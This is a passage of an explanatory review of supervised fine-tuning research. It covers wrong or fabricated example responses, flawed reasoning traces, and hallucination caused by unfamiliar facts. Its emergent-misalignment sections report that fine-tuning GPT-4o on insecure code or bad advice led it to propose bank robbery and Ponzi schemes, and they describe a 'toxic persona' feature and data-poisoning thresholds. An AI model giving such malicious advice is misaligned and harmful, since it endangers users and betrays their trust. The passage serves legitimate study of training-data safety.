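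Comparing the directions themselves does not require a judge. Xu measured how closely each base model's direction matched its assistant version's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The values were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen but only 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma. Turning Gemma into an assistant therefore changed this part of the network considerably, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model merely chooses among existing formats. SFT may not have caused all of that change. Zhao and colleagues had not used Gemma, Llama or Qwen because most such models either have assistant versions that combine SFT with training on preferences or lack an SFT-only version to compare.

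## What happens when the example responses are wrong?

The effect of wrong example responses depends on the kind of error they contain and on what researchers measure after fine-tuning. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows. If so, false responses should do little harm as long as they look like good answers. Some experiments roughly match this prediction, and training on wrong solutions has even improved models' mathematics. But after researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

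### Fabricated answers to expert questions

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FANNO*, generated instruction data with a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and noticed that its responses often looked accurate but contained invented information. To test whether this mattered, they selected about 1,000 expert-level instructions and had a language model answer each in four ways. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on each set of answers.

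| Response type | How the answers were to be written | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answer, correct or not | 54.86 | 79.33 | 45.56 | 47.40 | 56.79 |
| Cautious | May admit not knowing | 54.44 | 79.17 | 45.88 | 47.29 | 56.69 |
| Faithful | Use only the supplied documents | 55.03 | 78.63 | 45.66 | 42.82 | 55.54 |
| Adaptive | Use whatever is relevant in the documents | 55.63 | 78.71 | 45.86 | 42.76 | 55.74 |

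All four benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. ARC covers school science, HellaSwag covers common sense, and MMLU covers academic subjects, while TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Zhu and colleagues say the direct responses contain a lot of fabrication, yet these responses produced the highest average score and the highest score on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that truthfulness matters less than other qualities for activating a model's abilities.

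Nearly all of the gap comes from TruthfulQA. The averages over the other three benchmarks all lie between 59.8 and 60.1, with the adaptive responses slightly ahead of the direct ones. The TruthfulQA gap can also be explained without assuming that fabrication helps. Mistral-7B-Instruct itself scored 66.8 on that benchmark, so it was fairly good at avoiding popular misconceptions, which a model can be even if it invents details about obscure topics. Its direct answers pass on more of this knowledge than answers restricted to a web page, which pass on whatever the page contains.

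The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truth either. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many false claims each of the four sets contains, and the document-based answers differ from the others in source and probably in style. The direct and cautious answers are easier to compare because neither type uses documents. Their averages differ by only 0.1, which is not a detectable difference with about 1,000 examples and no reported repeat runs.

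The researchers report only multiple-choice scores for these four models, although they used AI judges to assess their main models' chat responses. A model might choose the right option in a test and still invent sources when it writes a paragraph. False answers could plausibly teach instruction following about as well as true ones, since Hewitt and colleagues' models learned to follow instructions by training on poems and recipes. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this directly.

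### Wrong working in mathematics and programming

Nobody knows how many claims in a large chat dataset are false, so researchers who want to vary the amount of error usually use mathematics and programming tasks, where they can check the answers. These tasks are only a stand-in for open-ended ones. The example response in a mathematics or programming dataset is a trace, the written working that leads to a final answer.

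*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of trace. People wrote the first kind, all of which were correct. For the other two, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers picked one attempt that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. They fine-tuned small base models on each kind and tested them on new problems. The datasets were GSM8K (school problems), MATH (competition problems), MBPP (short programming tasks) and Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number using a few given numbers. No human solutions exist for Countdown.

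| Task | Fine-tuned model | Human traces | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
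| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Fine-tuning on a model's wrong traces worked better than fine-tuning on people's correct traces in every available comparison. But when the same model wrote both sets, correct traces did better on everything except GSM8K, and about twice as well on Countdown.

The figures warrant some caution because they are the highest test accuracies at any point in training, which makes every dataset look better. The training sets were also small, with 594 examples for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP. Some of the gaps are small too. The difference between 17% and 19% on MATH is ten of the 500 test problems.

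### Why wrong traces can help

Chandra and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the larger model's traces are closer to what the small model would write itself. Before any training, Gemma-2-2B's SFT loss was 0.86 on the human traces for MATH and 0.58 on the wrong model-written ones, so it gave the wrong traces a much higher probability. To test this cause, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter one, which did better when trained on the paraphrases than on any other dataset.

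This supports the idea that wording matters, though perhaps not for the reason given. The paraphrases lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by only about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, which is a small change to explain a seven-point gain. Despite its instructions, the larger model may also have spelled out steps that the human writers had left implicit.

The other proposed cause is that a trace with a wrong answer can consist mostly of correct steps. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models and found only minor problems in six from the first model and seven from the second. They also read ten right-answer traces from each and found fundamental flaws in four from the first and two from the second. One of these flawed traces answers a problem in which a student must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics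 courses. The model counted some combinations twice, wrote 3 + 3 + 3, and got 9, which happens to be correct. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this trace and discard one that was correct until a slip in its last line.

To test this cause, the researchers prompted Gemma-2-27B to write thoroughly flawed solutions containing made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with traces that reached the right answer. As the flawed share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Without fine-tuning, it solved 12%. The starting loss was nearly the same for all five mixtures, between 0.55 and 0.59, so closeness to the model's own text can't explain the decline. The number of sound steps probably does. Closeness may still explain why model-written data with 25% flawed solutions did no worse than flawless human solutions.

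Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, provide evidence on whether it helps to train a model on text close to its own when all of the text is correct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions to mathematics problems, written either by a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or by a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained with reinforcement learning. Both sets improved its mathematics, but the solutions from the Qwen2.5-7B version gave better results on other kinds of reasoning. A mixture with 30% of the stronger model's solutions did better still, even though it was less close to the model's own writing.

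Some of this difference may come from the format of the answers. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, well below what guessing would give on questions with up to ten options. It had probably stopped stating its choice in a form that could be scored.

Hou and colleagues also added about 98,000 wrong-answer solutions to a set of about 39,000 right ones, and scores on general reasoning improved further. They suggest that the wrong solutions contain useful intermediate steps. The addition more than tripled the amount of data, so the result shows that adding wrong solutions can help, but it doesn't show that they help as much as the same number of right ones would.

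The Chinese company Kuaishou acted on a similar finding when training a model. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared training on correct solutions only with training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the correct-only data did better when the training problems were easy (45.0% to 40.2%), and the mixture did slightly better when they were hard (47.3% to 45.6%). Two other tests showed the same pattern with gaps of about a point or less, and the researchers found no significant difference overall. Because 88% of their data counted as hard, they left their 1.5 million examples unfiltered.

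Su and colleagues think that wrong solutions to hard problems help by providing a contrast between valid and invalid reasoning. This is doubtful for SFT, because the data doesn't indicate which solutions are wrong. A simpler explanation is that the wrong solutions are partly correct, since a failed attempt at a hard problem may contain several pages of valid algebra. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of 1.7 points is weak evidence for either explanation.

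### Corruption by rule

All of these wrong traces came from a model, which makes it hard to know exactly what was wrong with them. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, instead used a program to insert errors into correct GSM8K solutions. The program changed one equation, for example by multiplying instead of dividing, and carried the false result through to the end. The researchers varied the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on each of the 361 resulting datasets, one of which was uncorrupted.

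On average, accuracy fell steadily from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupt, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. An error in the first equation lowered accuracy more than one in the last. Accuracy fell most when correct working was followed by a wrong final answer, and least when wrong working was followed by the right one. This makes sense because the test grades only the last number, so a model that learns to calculate correctly and then write down a different number will fail nearly every time.

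The researchers then trained each model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of the earlier data, and the model trained on the worst corrupted dataset finished only 1.8 points below the one trained on clean data. Reinforcement learning without prior SFT reached only 35%. So the corrupt examples still taught the model something useful, which Misra and colleagues take to be the form of a solution.

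They also tried eight short nonsense examples, such as the claim that 655 + 115 = 26. After SFT on these eight and the same reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions. Eight correct sums gave only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason for false sums to work better than true ones, so the eight-point gap suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run. The experiment also used only one small model and one easy dataset.

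### From worked solutions to chat

Closeness to the model's own writing probably matters for chat too, because the human answers in an open-ended dataset differ from that writing at least as much as human-written mathematics does. Although Zhu and colleagues didn't measure closeness, it might explain their result, since their direct answers were ordinary model prose while the document-based ones borrowed from web pages.

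The benefit of partly correct steps is less likely to carry over to open-ended writing such as biographies. An algebra step is useful in many other problems, so a solution with nine valid steps and one mistake still teaches mostly valid algebra. A biography with nine true dates and one false one teaches nine facts about one person, which don't help the model write the next biography. A model can reuse only the structure and confident tone of a false biography. Even true claims can cause problems if the model didn't already know them, as the next section explains.

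The recovery in Misra and colleagues' experiment depends on a reward that recognizes right answers, which most chat data lacks.

The reasoning studies tested only accuracy on problems. None of them asked the models trained on wrong solutions for advice about money or for an opinion about humanity.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for harmful behavior on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain.

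Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

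The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power didn't count on its own. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of the worst by hand.

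| Training data | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, any domain | None |
| Obviously wrong answers | Substantial, at similar rates in all domains |
| Subtly wrong answers | Slightly higher on average |
| Insecure code | Present, but lower than with bad advice |

The bank robbery came from one of the car-maintenance models. Grading may explain part of the gap between obvious and subtle errors, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

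Two further experiments rule out simple explanations for the misalignment. In the first, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after the fine-tuning. It hadn't shown general misalignment before, so damage to GPT-4o's safety training alone can't explain the effect. In the second, the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model also became misaligned in several domains, although it wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. The effect therefore doesn't require subtle traces of malice in the wrong answers that GPT-4o had written under instructions to be wrong.

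### The features behind it

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions increased most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether misalignment changed.

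Ten features had a strong effect. The most important one responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and also to prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by assigning it a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

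Their explanation is that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, because its training text contains many. When the example responses are bad advice, one way to lower the SFT loss is to strengthen the features for speakers who give bad advice. The model then also becomes more likely to say other things those speakers say. The reasoning models sometimes described themselves in their chain of thought as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", which is some direct evidence for this explanation.

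The features only partly match the behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but didn't increase factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on subtly wrong answers suggested illegal acts less often than those trained on obviously wrong ones, and a feature for understatement was more active in them. So the data seem to strengthen a mixture of features that depends on how the answers are wrong.

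The effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model was also more likely to write insecure code after training on health advice than after training on secure code, so the health advice suppressed the broader misalignment better than it suppressed the original habit.

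### How much bad data is too much?

Real datasets contain some bad answers among many good ones, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were wrong for subtly wrong health advice, and once 75% were wrong for insecure code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at only 5%, before the model's answers to the test questions showed any misalignment. These thresholds were measured on one model, with one amount of training and 44 questions, and the researchers note that deliberate poisoning can work with a much smaller share of bad examples.

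In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a larger set of mixtures. They covered code, finance, health and law, and made 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the 6,000 examples correct. They measured competence with 100 questions per domain, and misalignment with the earlier studies' questions.

Their paper contradicts itself about small shares of bad data. The abstract holds that 10–25% incorrect data severely reduces competence but leaves conduct alone. The results section calls the effect of the same share insignificant on both, and the discussion describes a steep drop in both. The descriptions of the individual curves are more consistent:

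| Domain | Competence as the correct share rises | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Improves gradually | No effect at any mixture |
| Finance, health, law | Jumps between 10% and 25% correct, then levels off | Noticeable only when more than 75% is incorrect |

On this reading, competence suffers most when bad examples heavily outnumber good ones, and bad examples damage conduct less easily than competence. Both studies also found that bad code was less likely than bad advice to cause misalignment. The alarming statements seem to come from comparing the fine-tuned models with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, which scored 96% to 100% on the domain questions. The researchers plot that original model as the point for "100% correct" data, but they never trained a model on correct data alone. Fine-tuning itself, rather than the errors, could therefore have caused some of the drop. The original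 model gave one dangerous answer in 400, so a tenfold increase would still be only 10 in 400.

A disagreement remains about health advice, where Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when 25% of the data was incorrect and Ouyang and colleagues saw it only above 75%. Sampling may explain the difference, because Ouyang and colleagues always took the model's most probable response. A model that would give a malicious answer one time in ten can look safe under that procedure, because its most probable answer is harmless. The 25% threshold is therefore the safer guide for an assistant that thousands of people use.

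### Which examples do the damage

If a few terrible examples caused most of the misalignment, developers could find and delete them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on OpenAI's datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned several open models, mainly OLMo 3 7B, and estimated each example's influence on misalignment:

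$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_m)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the model's tendency to give harmful answers on the test questions, and $w_m$ is the weight of example $z_m$ in training. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_m)$ shows how the example's loss changes with the model's parameters, and $\nabla_\theta \phi$ shows the same for $\phi$. An example has high influence if lowering its loss also raises $\phi$. The matrix $H^{-1}$ corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some parameters than to others.

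The researchers then checked the estimates by removing examples and training again. After training on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers to the test questions about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Some examples therefore contribute more to the misalignment than others, but most of it remains after the most influential fifth are removed.

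Training on a random 5% of the data, or roughly 300 examples, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. The misalignment rate was up to 60% after training on the most influential 5%, but only 20% with a different selection of 5%. This difference is partly due to how well the model learned to give bad advice. After training on the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the data.

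Every model tested became misaligned, but the examples that mattered most differed from model to model. In most cases, a harmfulness score from a separate safety classifier was also a weaker guide than influence to which examples mattered. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed list of dangerous examples, or on deleting whatever looks worst to a reader. The results fit the idea that nearly all the examples push the model in the same direction, some more strongly than others.

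### Why some errors spread

A slip in arithmetic says little about the person who made it, because careful people make such slips too. Advice never to see a doctor says a great deal, because hardly anyone who means well would give it. If fine-tuning strengthens whichever kind of speaker would plausibly have written the examples, the two errors should have very different effects. Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this idea. For two possible speakers, one malicious and one careful, the odds after seeing the examples are:

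$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{careful})}$$

Suppose the odds that a speaker is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and a malicious speaker is ten times as likely as a non-malicious one to write each piece of harmful advice. After six such examples, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of malice. Misremembered dates that both speakers are equally likely to write don't change the odds, however many there are.

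The formula could also explain why the tolerable share of bad data might differ between domains. If one piece of harmful health advice counts as much as three correct answers, the odds favour malice once more than 25% of the examples are harmful. If three insecure programs count as much as one secure program, because honest programmers often write insecure code, the threshold is 75%. These ratios were chosen to fit the thresholds found by Wang and colleagues, who attribute the weaker effect of code to how they generated it. The formula also doesn't predict the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity when only 5% of the examples are bad. The comparison is loose because SFT adjusts a network's weights rather than calculating odds.

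The best evidence for the explanation comes from experiments that keep the bad responses but change what they imply about their writer. Paulo and colleagues recount that Betley and colleagues' models did not become misaligned when the training prompts made clear that the insecure code was for educational purposes. Those prompts leave the code just as insecure but imply that a helpful teacher wrote it. Later studies found similar effects with other data. The experiments on internal features also show that changing how strongly a model represents a dubious character changes how the model behaves.

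Other findings fit this explanation less well. Wrong answers about mathematics and science caused roughly as much misalignment as wrong answers about health, although a false statement about algebra does little to suggest that its writer wants to hurt anyone. A run of 6,000 wrong answers may look deliberate whatever the subject. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned after brief training on ordinary human-written data, which has no apparent malicious speaker. The model also became slightly incoherent, so this may be a different problem.

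No study described here directly compares the effects of deliberate and unintended errors. Wang and colleagues used only deliberately wrong answers and measured the model's conduct. The wrong solutions in the reasoning studies were mostly a model's failed attempts to solve the problem, and the researchers measured only accuracy. A direct test would train one model on each kind of error, matched for subject and frequency, and then ask both models the same 44 questions. It could start with Chandra and colleagues' thoroughly flawed solutions, because the larger model made those errors on purpose.

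A writer's intention can affect the model only if it changes the text. If an honest writer and a saboteur both give the wrong dose of a medicine in the same words, the SFT loss is identical, so any difference in effect must come from the pattern across many examples. Honest errors are usually mixed with correct answers and not biased in any one direction, while a saboteur's doses are always wrong and always dangerous. So a chat dataset with scattered false dates should mainly make a model less accurate. A dataset whose health answers all come from one unreliable website is closer to the saboteur's, even if everyone who wrote for the site meant well.

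## Why can true responses teach a model to invent facts?

Even true example responses can lead a model to invent facts if they contain facts that the base model doesn't know. Suppose an SFT dataset pairs a request for a biography of Maja Jager with an accurate response, which says that she is a Danish archer born on 22 December 1991. A small base model may never have linked her name to archery or to any date, but training still makes it give a higher probability to "archer" and "1991".

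The model could lower its loss by memorizing the facts about Jager. It could also learn the general pattern that a request for a biography gets a reply with an exact date of birth and no hedging. Suppose the dataset covers many obscure people whose birth years are spread evenly across a century. A model that hasn't learned any of these years minimizes its loss by giving each year a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss for each biography. If it gave a probability of 0.9 to "I don't know", each year would get only 0.001, which would add 6.9. No example response includes such an admission, so training discourages it. When a user later asks about another person whose birth year the model hasn't learned, it gives a year that has a 1% chance of being right.

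The same true biography can therefore be good training data for one model and harmful for another. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, traced the problem to a gap in knowledge, since the person who writes a demonstration may know more than the model that imitates it.

### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on short factual questions, a stand-in for open-ended responses that can be scored exactly. They asked the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, and they used these answers to sort the facts into four categories. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size from each category and tested it on new questions from all four.

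| Training facts | Base model's answers before fine-tuning | Accuracy, training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and most of the harm came once it had learned them. After 50 passes over unknown facts, it answered only 55.8% of highly known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Across datasets with different mixtures, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

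$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and $U$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of questions that weren't in the training data, though by less.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the questions in the dataset were unknown to the model, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of questions, so its correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, while its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

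### New facts and forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that training a model on new facts makes it forget old ones. They also used short questions, mainly with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and held out other known facts for testing. The known training facts taught it the question-and-answer format. Any loss of accuracy on the held-out facts would mean it could no longer give answers it had given before.

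Accuracy on the held-out facts first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy didn't fall.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
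| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Attention layers move information between tokens. Training only these layers taught the model the format but hardly any new facts, which is useful if a developer only wants the format. However, Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix on larger models that training the full attention block isn't enough to prevent forgetting, so this remedy needs more testing.

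Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts too. The researchers first train the model for one pass on known facts and keep a frozen copy of it. They then train on all the facts with a second term in the loss, shown here in simplified form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The model can still learn that Jager was born in 1991, but the term penalizes it for changing its other predictions. Penalizing changes to the weights instead worked much less well.

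Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and responses. Standard SFT lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from the peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation. However, the peak was the highest value in any of the three runs, and the test had only 229 questions. Standard SFT scored only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six questions. The evidence for forgetting on realistic data is therefore slight, although the controlled experiment shows it clearly.

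To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were place-like and by at most 4 when they were random labels. Names that moderately resembled those of real places had effects between the two.

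Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a shared memory. Each place has an internal representation $k$, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to:

$$\eta\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}}, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the inner product measures how much the two representations overlap. Bergadena overlaps with Milan far more than a random label does, so it causes more interference.

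### Forgetting and guessing

Kaplan and colleagues regard the random labels as evidence against the idea that SFT simply teaches a model to answer without knowledge. If it did, they reason, any unknown fact should do similar damage, whatever the name looks like. This counts against the model learning to guess on every question. But a model could learn to guess only when a question looks unfamiliar and would still answer correctly about Milan.

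Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that narrower version. They propose that a model learns a single "blind guess" for everything it doesn't know:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, y_i)$$

After SFT, a model's predictions for unfamiliar questions move toward the mixture of responses attached to the unfamiliar training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model chose the right letter for familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities for B and C each approached 50%.

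They also used "I don't know" as the training answer to some trivia questions. When those were the unfamiliar questions, the model said it more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned regardless of familiarity, the model said it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Forgetting and guessing explain different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning. A base model that had never learned about Jager couldn't forget her, so they wouldn't count an invented biography of her. Their remedy, self-distillation, probably doesn't prevent guessing, because it keeps the new model close to a frozen copy that has learned to answer every question. A habit of guessing about unfamiliar people also doesn't explain why a model loses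 facts it used to recall reliably.

Both errors could nevertheless have a common cause. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught a small model some of these biographies before SFT, so they knew which facts were new to it. When every fact of one type in the SFT data was new, such as every person's university, the model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it already knew about. A few new facts did more damage when they were the only examples of their type than when the data also included known facts of that type.

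As the share of unknown facts rose, the model also attended less to the person's name when it began its answer. A model that relies less on the name and more on the rest of the question will give an answer of the right type but for the wrong person. This error would look like forgetting if the model had already learned about the person, and like guessing otherwise. The link between attention and errors is mainly a correlation, but adding a small number of known facts late in training restored the attention and reduced the errors.

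### Rewriting responses to fit the model

In knowledge-aligned SFT, developers limit each example response to claims within the base model's existing knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this method on 3,468 English examples from OpenAssistant. The paper's own main method, Recall Rewrite, uses GPT-5-mini for every step except answering the test questions.

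GPT-5-mini first splits each response into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and simple reasoning. For each remaining claim it writes five questions, and the base model, Qwen3-4B, answers each question twice. GPT-5-mini then marks each of the ten answers as confirming the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it. If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of confirming and contradicting answers to question $j$, the claim counts as known when:

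$$\#\{j : e_j \geq 1\} \geq 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \geq 1\} \leq 2$$

At least two questions must therefore produce a confirming answer, and at most two may produce a contradicting one. Requiring two confirmations guards against a question that reveals its own answer, and allowing two contradictions accounts for vague questions with several valid answers. Finally, GPT-5-mini removes the unknown claims and rewrites the response, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

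By this rule, 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge counted as known to the base model. The method removed the other 8,199 and turned 302 responses into refusals. One original response correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the rewrite left out the 85% figure. The rule can also keep false claims, because a misconception that the base model repeats consistently counts as known.

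The method removed some claims by mistake. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers about when Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania. But the questions also asked for the city, and answers to three of them named the wrong city, so the method discarded the claim. Seven of the 302 refusals replaced responses from which the method had removed nothing.

### Fewer false claims, fewer true ones

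Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on each version of the data and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. Language models split the biographies into claims and checked each claim against those pages. FLAME, one of the alternatives, replaces responses to factual prompts with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's responses but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNITcut keeps the original responses but removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. In the table, the numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the two columns before them.

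| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims (approx.) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 | 39.9 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 | 76.4 |

FLAME brought no improvement, because a base model's own responses also contain invented claims. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused half of the requests and stated about half as many true facts.

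FActScore overstates the method's accuracy because it averages the share of supported claims over all responses and counts each refusal as 100%. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Based on the figures in the table, the biographies the Recall Rewrite model wrote averaged only about 52%, and its refusals raised the score to 76.4%.

Even the rise from 36.0% to 56.2% came in large part from refusals, although that measure excludes them. Recall Rewrite mostly refused to describe people the ordinary model got wrong. On the 248 people both models described, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, so about 49% were supported. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56%. By this calculation, about 12 of the 20 points came from skipping the hardest people and about 8 from writing better biographies.

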